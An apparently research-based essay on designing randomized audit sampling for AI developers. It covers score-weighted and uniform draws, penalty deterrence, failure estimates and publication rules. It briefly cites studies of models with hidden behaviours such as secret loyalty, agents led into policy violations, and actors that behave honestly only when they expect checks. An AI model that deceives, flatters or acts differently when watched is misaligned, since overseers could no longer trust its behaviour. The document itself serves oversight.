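The highest risk score could plausibly be ten times the lowest. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI auditor tried to lead another AI agent into breaking 20 policies, and automated checks caught violations more than ten times as often for some policies as for others. A risk score also includes harm, which could widen or narrow the gap.

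The score draw gives each family a chance equal to 12 times its share of the total score. The uniform draw gives each one 4/40. The two draws are independent, so a high-scoring family misses both with probability 0.40 × 0.90, and its selection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.64.

A family that comes up in both draws gets a double-length test. This happens to 1.2 families per round on average, so the 16 slots cover about 15 different families.

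*Simulation-based randomized systematic PPS sampling under substitution of units* (Thompson and Wu, 2008) describes a simple way to get exactly 0.60, 0.48 and 0.06. The regulator puts the families in random order and lays them end to end along a line 12 units long, giving each a length equal to its chance in the score draw. It picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, then selects the family at that point and at one-unit steps after it. No family is longer than one unit, so none can be selected twice.

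The more natural method, picking one family at a time by score and redrawing any duplicates, would leave the regulator using the wrong weights. *Sampling with probabilities proportional to size* explains that each pick changes the odds for the families that remain. Here, the high group would have a chance of about 0.56 in the score draw and the low group about 0.08.

Replacing a test that the auditor can't run causes a similar problem. Thompson and Wu worked on a tobacco survey in China. Some of the selected districts refused to take part, so the survey team drew substitutes. In one example, a district's true selection probability was 0.81, but a calculation that ignored the substitution gave 0.89. They found the true figure by simulating the whole procedure a million times and counting how often it selected each district. The regulator could run the same kind of simulation whenever a developer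 doesn't provide the access a test needs.

### Checking deterrence

Suppose neglecting a family saves the developer $2 million. The deterrence condition then requires a penalty of at least $2 million ÷ (p × d), where d is the detection power.

| Group | Penalty needed if tests never miss | Penalty needed if tests miss half of violations |
|---|---|---|
| High | $3.1 million | $6.3 million |
| Middle | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
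| Low | $13.0 million | $26.0 million |

A penalty of $15 million therefore deters neglect in all 40 families if the tests are perfect, but only in the high and middle groups if d is one half. It no longer deters neglect in the low group once d falls below about 0.87. If d is one half, a developer that neglected all 20 low-scoring families would save $40 million and expect to pay about $23 million in penalties.

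Real tests may well miss that much. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country. How often an automated investigator succeeded varied greatly with how the behavior was trained into the model. A regulator that measured d on easy cases could set the penalty far too low.

If care only reduces the chance of a violation from 70% to 30%, as in the earlier example, the regulator would need a penalty of about $32 million to deter neglect in the low group, even with perfect tests.

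The regulator may not be able to raise the penalty, but it can move slots from the score draw to the uniform draw. The last column below shows the tested families' average share of the total risk score. Every test costs the same here, so this is also the harm the regulator could expect to find, as a share of what it could expect to find by testing everything.

| Slots by score | Uniform slots | p, high group | p, low group | Penalty needed for the low group, d = 1 | Penalty needed for the low group, d = 0.5 | Share of total score tested |
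|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.15 | $13.0 million | $26.0 million | 55% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.23 | $8.6 million | $17.2 million | 47% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.27 | $7.3 million | $14.7 million | 44% |
| 0 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $5.0 million | $10.0 million | 40% |

With ten uniform slots, the $15 million penalty deters neglect in every family even when tests miss half of all violations. However, this split finds about a fifth less harm than the original split would have. The margin is very thin, because deterring neglect in the low group takes a penalty of $14.7 million.

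### Estimating how many families fail

Suppose the auditor runs the original plan, and two families fail: deception, from the high group, and flattery, from the low group. With inverse-probability weighting, the estimated number of failing families is

1 ÷ 0.64 + 1 ÷ 0.154 = 1.6 + 6.5 ≈ 8.

Most of that estimate comes from flattery, since each failure in the low group counts as about six and a half failures. The estimate would have been 1.6 if the draw had not included flattery, and about 14.5 if it had included a second failure from the low group as well as flattery. The standard error is roughly 6.

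Very different models could easily produce the same result. The next table gives the chance of finding exactly one failure in the high group and one in the low group, assuming that tests never miss:

| Families that really fail | Chance of this result |
|---|---|
| 2 (one high, one low) | About 10% |
| 8 (two high, six low) | About 20% |
| 17 (two high, fifteen low) | About 10% |

The regulator can be sure that at least two families fail, but eight is only a slightly better guess for the total than two or 17. If the tests miss half of all violations, the estimate doubles to 16 and becomes even less certain.

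Drawing by score works well for measurement when the quantity being measured tracks the scores. Thompson and Wu call the weighted estimate extremely efficient when that correlation is high. Total harm could track the experts' scores if those scores are good. A simple count of failing families is much less likely to, because a family can score low either because it rarely fails or because its failures, though perhaps frequent, do little damage, as may be the case with flattery.

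The uniform draw keeps the weights from getting much larger. Every family has at least a 0.10 chance of selection, however low its score, so no failure can count more than ten times. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) describes the general technique, called defensive importance sampling, which mixes a safe distribution into a targeted one. As the safe share grows, the estimate loses the benefit of good targeting. The EU's residue rules also set a minimum. With a few exceptions, each subgroup of banned or unauthorized drugs must get at least 5% of the samples for a given type of food.

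### Spending the reserve

The developer says it has fixed both problems, and the regulator now has four slots for checking the fixes. It uses two on deception, one on flattery, and one on a family close to deception, such as concealing mistakes in the model's own work. The auditor writes new templates for all four slots.

Deception gets two slots because one clean retest would be weak evidence that a fix had worked. Suppose that fixes work half the time, roughly as they did for the worst polluters in the EPA data, and that d is one half. After one clean retest, the chance that the violation remained would still be one in three. A second clean retest would reduce it to one in five if its scenarios were different enough to catch what the first set missed.

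The regulator keeps these four results out of the weighted estimate because it chose the families after seeing the first results, but it uses them to update its risk scores. If nothing had failed in the first 16 tests, it could have used the reserve on the highest-scoring families it had not yet tested, and also recorded those results separately.

The second round begins when the developer releases its next model. Before the first round, experts put the chance of a deception violation at 40%, with the weight of five earlier trials, and the chance of a flattery violation at 5%, with the weight of 20. If regulators count only the two original failures and leave the other 38 families unchanged, the estimates rise to 50% for deception and 9.5% for flattery.

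| Family | p in the first round | p in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Flattery | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Other high-scoring families | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Other middle-scoring families | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Other low-scoring families | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Flattery's score nearly doubles, but its selection probability rises by only about five percentage points, because most of that probability comes from the uniform draw. A $15 million penalty would still not deter neglect of flattery if tests miss half of violations. If the regulator wants to be sure of catching a repeat, it should promise in advance to spend one of the second round's reserve slots on flattery. The other families lose almost nothing, since the follow-up uses the reserve instead of their share of the draw.

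Suppose the second round finds a single failure, in another high-scoring family. The estimate for this model is 1.6 failing families, down from eight. The drop could easily be luck, though a newspaper might report that the developer had fixed most of its problems. The regulator would do better to publish an average over several models, which is about 4.8 after two rounds.

### What the regulator publishes

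Before the draw, the regulator publishes the standard, the scoring rules, the list of 40 families, the 12–4–4 split, and each family's selection probability. It also publishes a hash of its random seed. It should settle the split before publishing, to avoid announcing a probability too low to deter neglect.

Behavior families don't need to be kept private, so a public list also lets anyone check that all 40 are included. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* designs a draw for tax audits that anyone can check, but it has to hide people's identities, so the tax authority could leave someone off the list without the public noticing.

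The regulator keeps the drawn families secret until testing is over. In the July 2026 version of their simulation, Burnat and Davidson had the auditor keep a random schedule private. One firm lied in every round, and another guessed the schedule and told the truth only in the rounds it expected the auditor to check. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs.

After testing, the regulator reveals the seed and the draw. It publishes every result, including passes and tests the auditor could not finish, and reports how it spent the reserve. It publishes scenarios only after the auditor has retired them, and it never publishes a transcript that contains working instructions for a weapon.

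### Two simpler plans

The regulator could instead give all 20 slots to the 20 highest-scoring families, or draw 20 families uniformly at random. The table compares these alternatives with the original plan, assuming a $15 million penalty. The last two rows also assume that eight families fail (four high, two middle and two low) and that tests never miss a failure.

| | Mixed plan | All by score | All uniform |
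|---|---|---|---|
| p for high, middle and low groups | 0.64, 0.53, 0.15 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Share of total score tested | 55%, before using the reserve | 90% | 50% |
| Families deterred if tests never miss | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Families deterred if tests miss half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Average estimate of failing families | 8 | None for the low group | 8 |
| Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | About 3.7 | None for the low group | About 2.6 |

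Testing strictly by score finds the most harm by a wide margin, but it neither deters neglect in the 20 low-scoring families nor checks their scores. Regulators could instead draw all 20 slots in proportion to score, which would give high-, middle- and low-scoring families selection probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. This would cover 83% of the total score and still allow a noisy estimate for all 40 families. Deterring neglect in the low-scoring group would require a penalty of $20 million, even with perfect tests.

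The uniform plan deters neglect in every family, gives the steadiest estimate, and tests nearly as much of the total score as the mixed plan does before the reserve. In the tax experiment by Henderson and colleagues, by contrast, choosing by predicted value found more than three times as much money as choosing at random. The gap is smaller here because half of the families have fairly high scores, so a family picked at random is often worth testing. If help with biological weapons alone accounted for half of the total score, the uniform plan would miss it in every second round.

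The uniform plan's advantage also comes partly from having no reserve. If it held back four slots too, each family's selection probability would fall to 0.4 and the share of the score tested would fall to 40%, compared with 55% for the mixed plan. The uniform plan's estimate would have a spread of about 3.1, and the penalty would still deter neglect in all 40 families even if tests missed half of violations.

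A regulator that trusts its scores and has good tests could reasonably choose the mixed plan. If its tests miss half of all violations and it cannot raise the penalty above $15 million, it should use at least ten uniform slots, plus a few more for margin.
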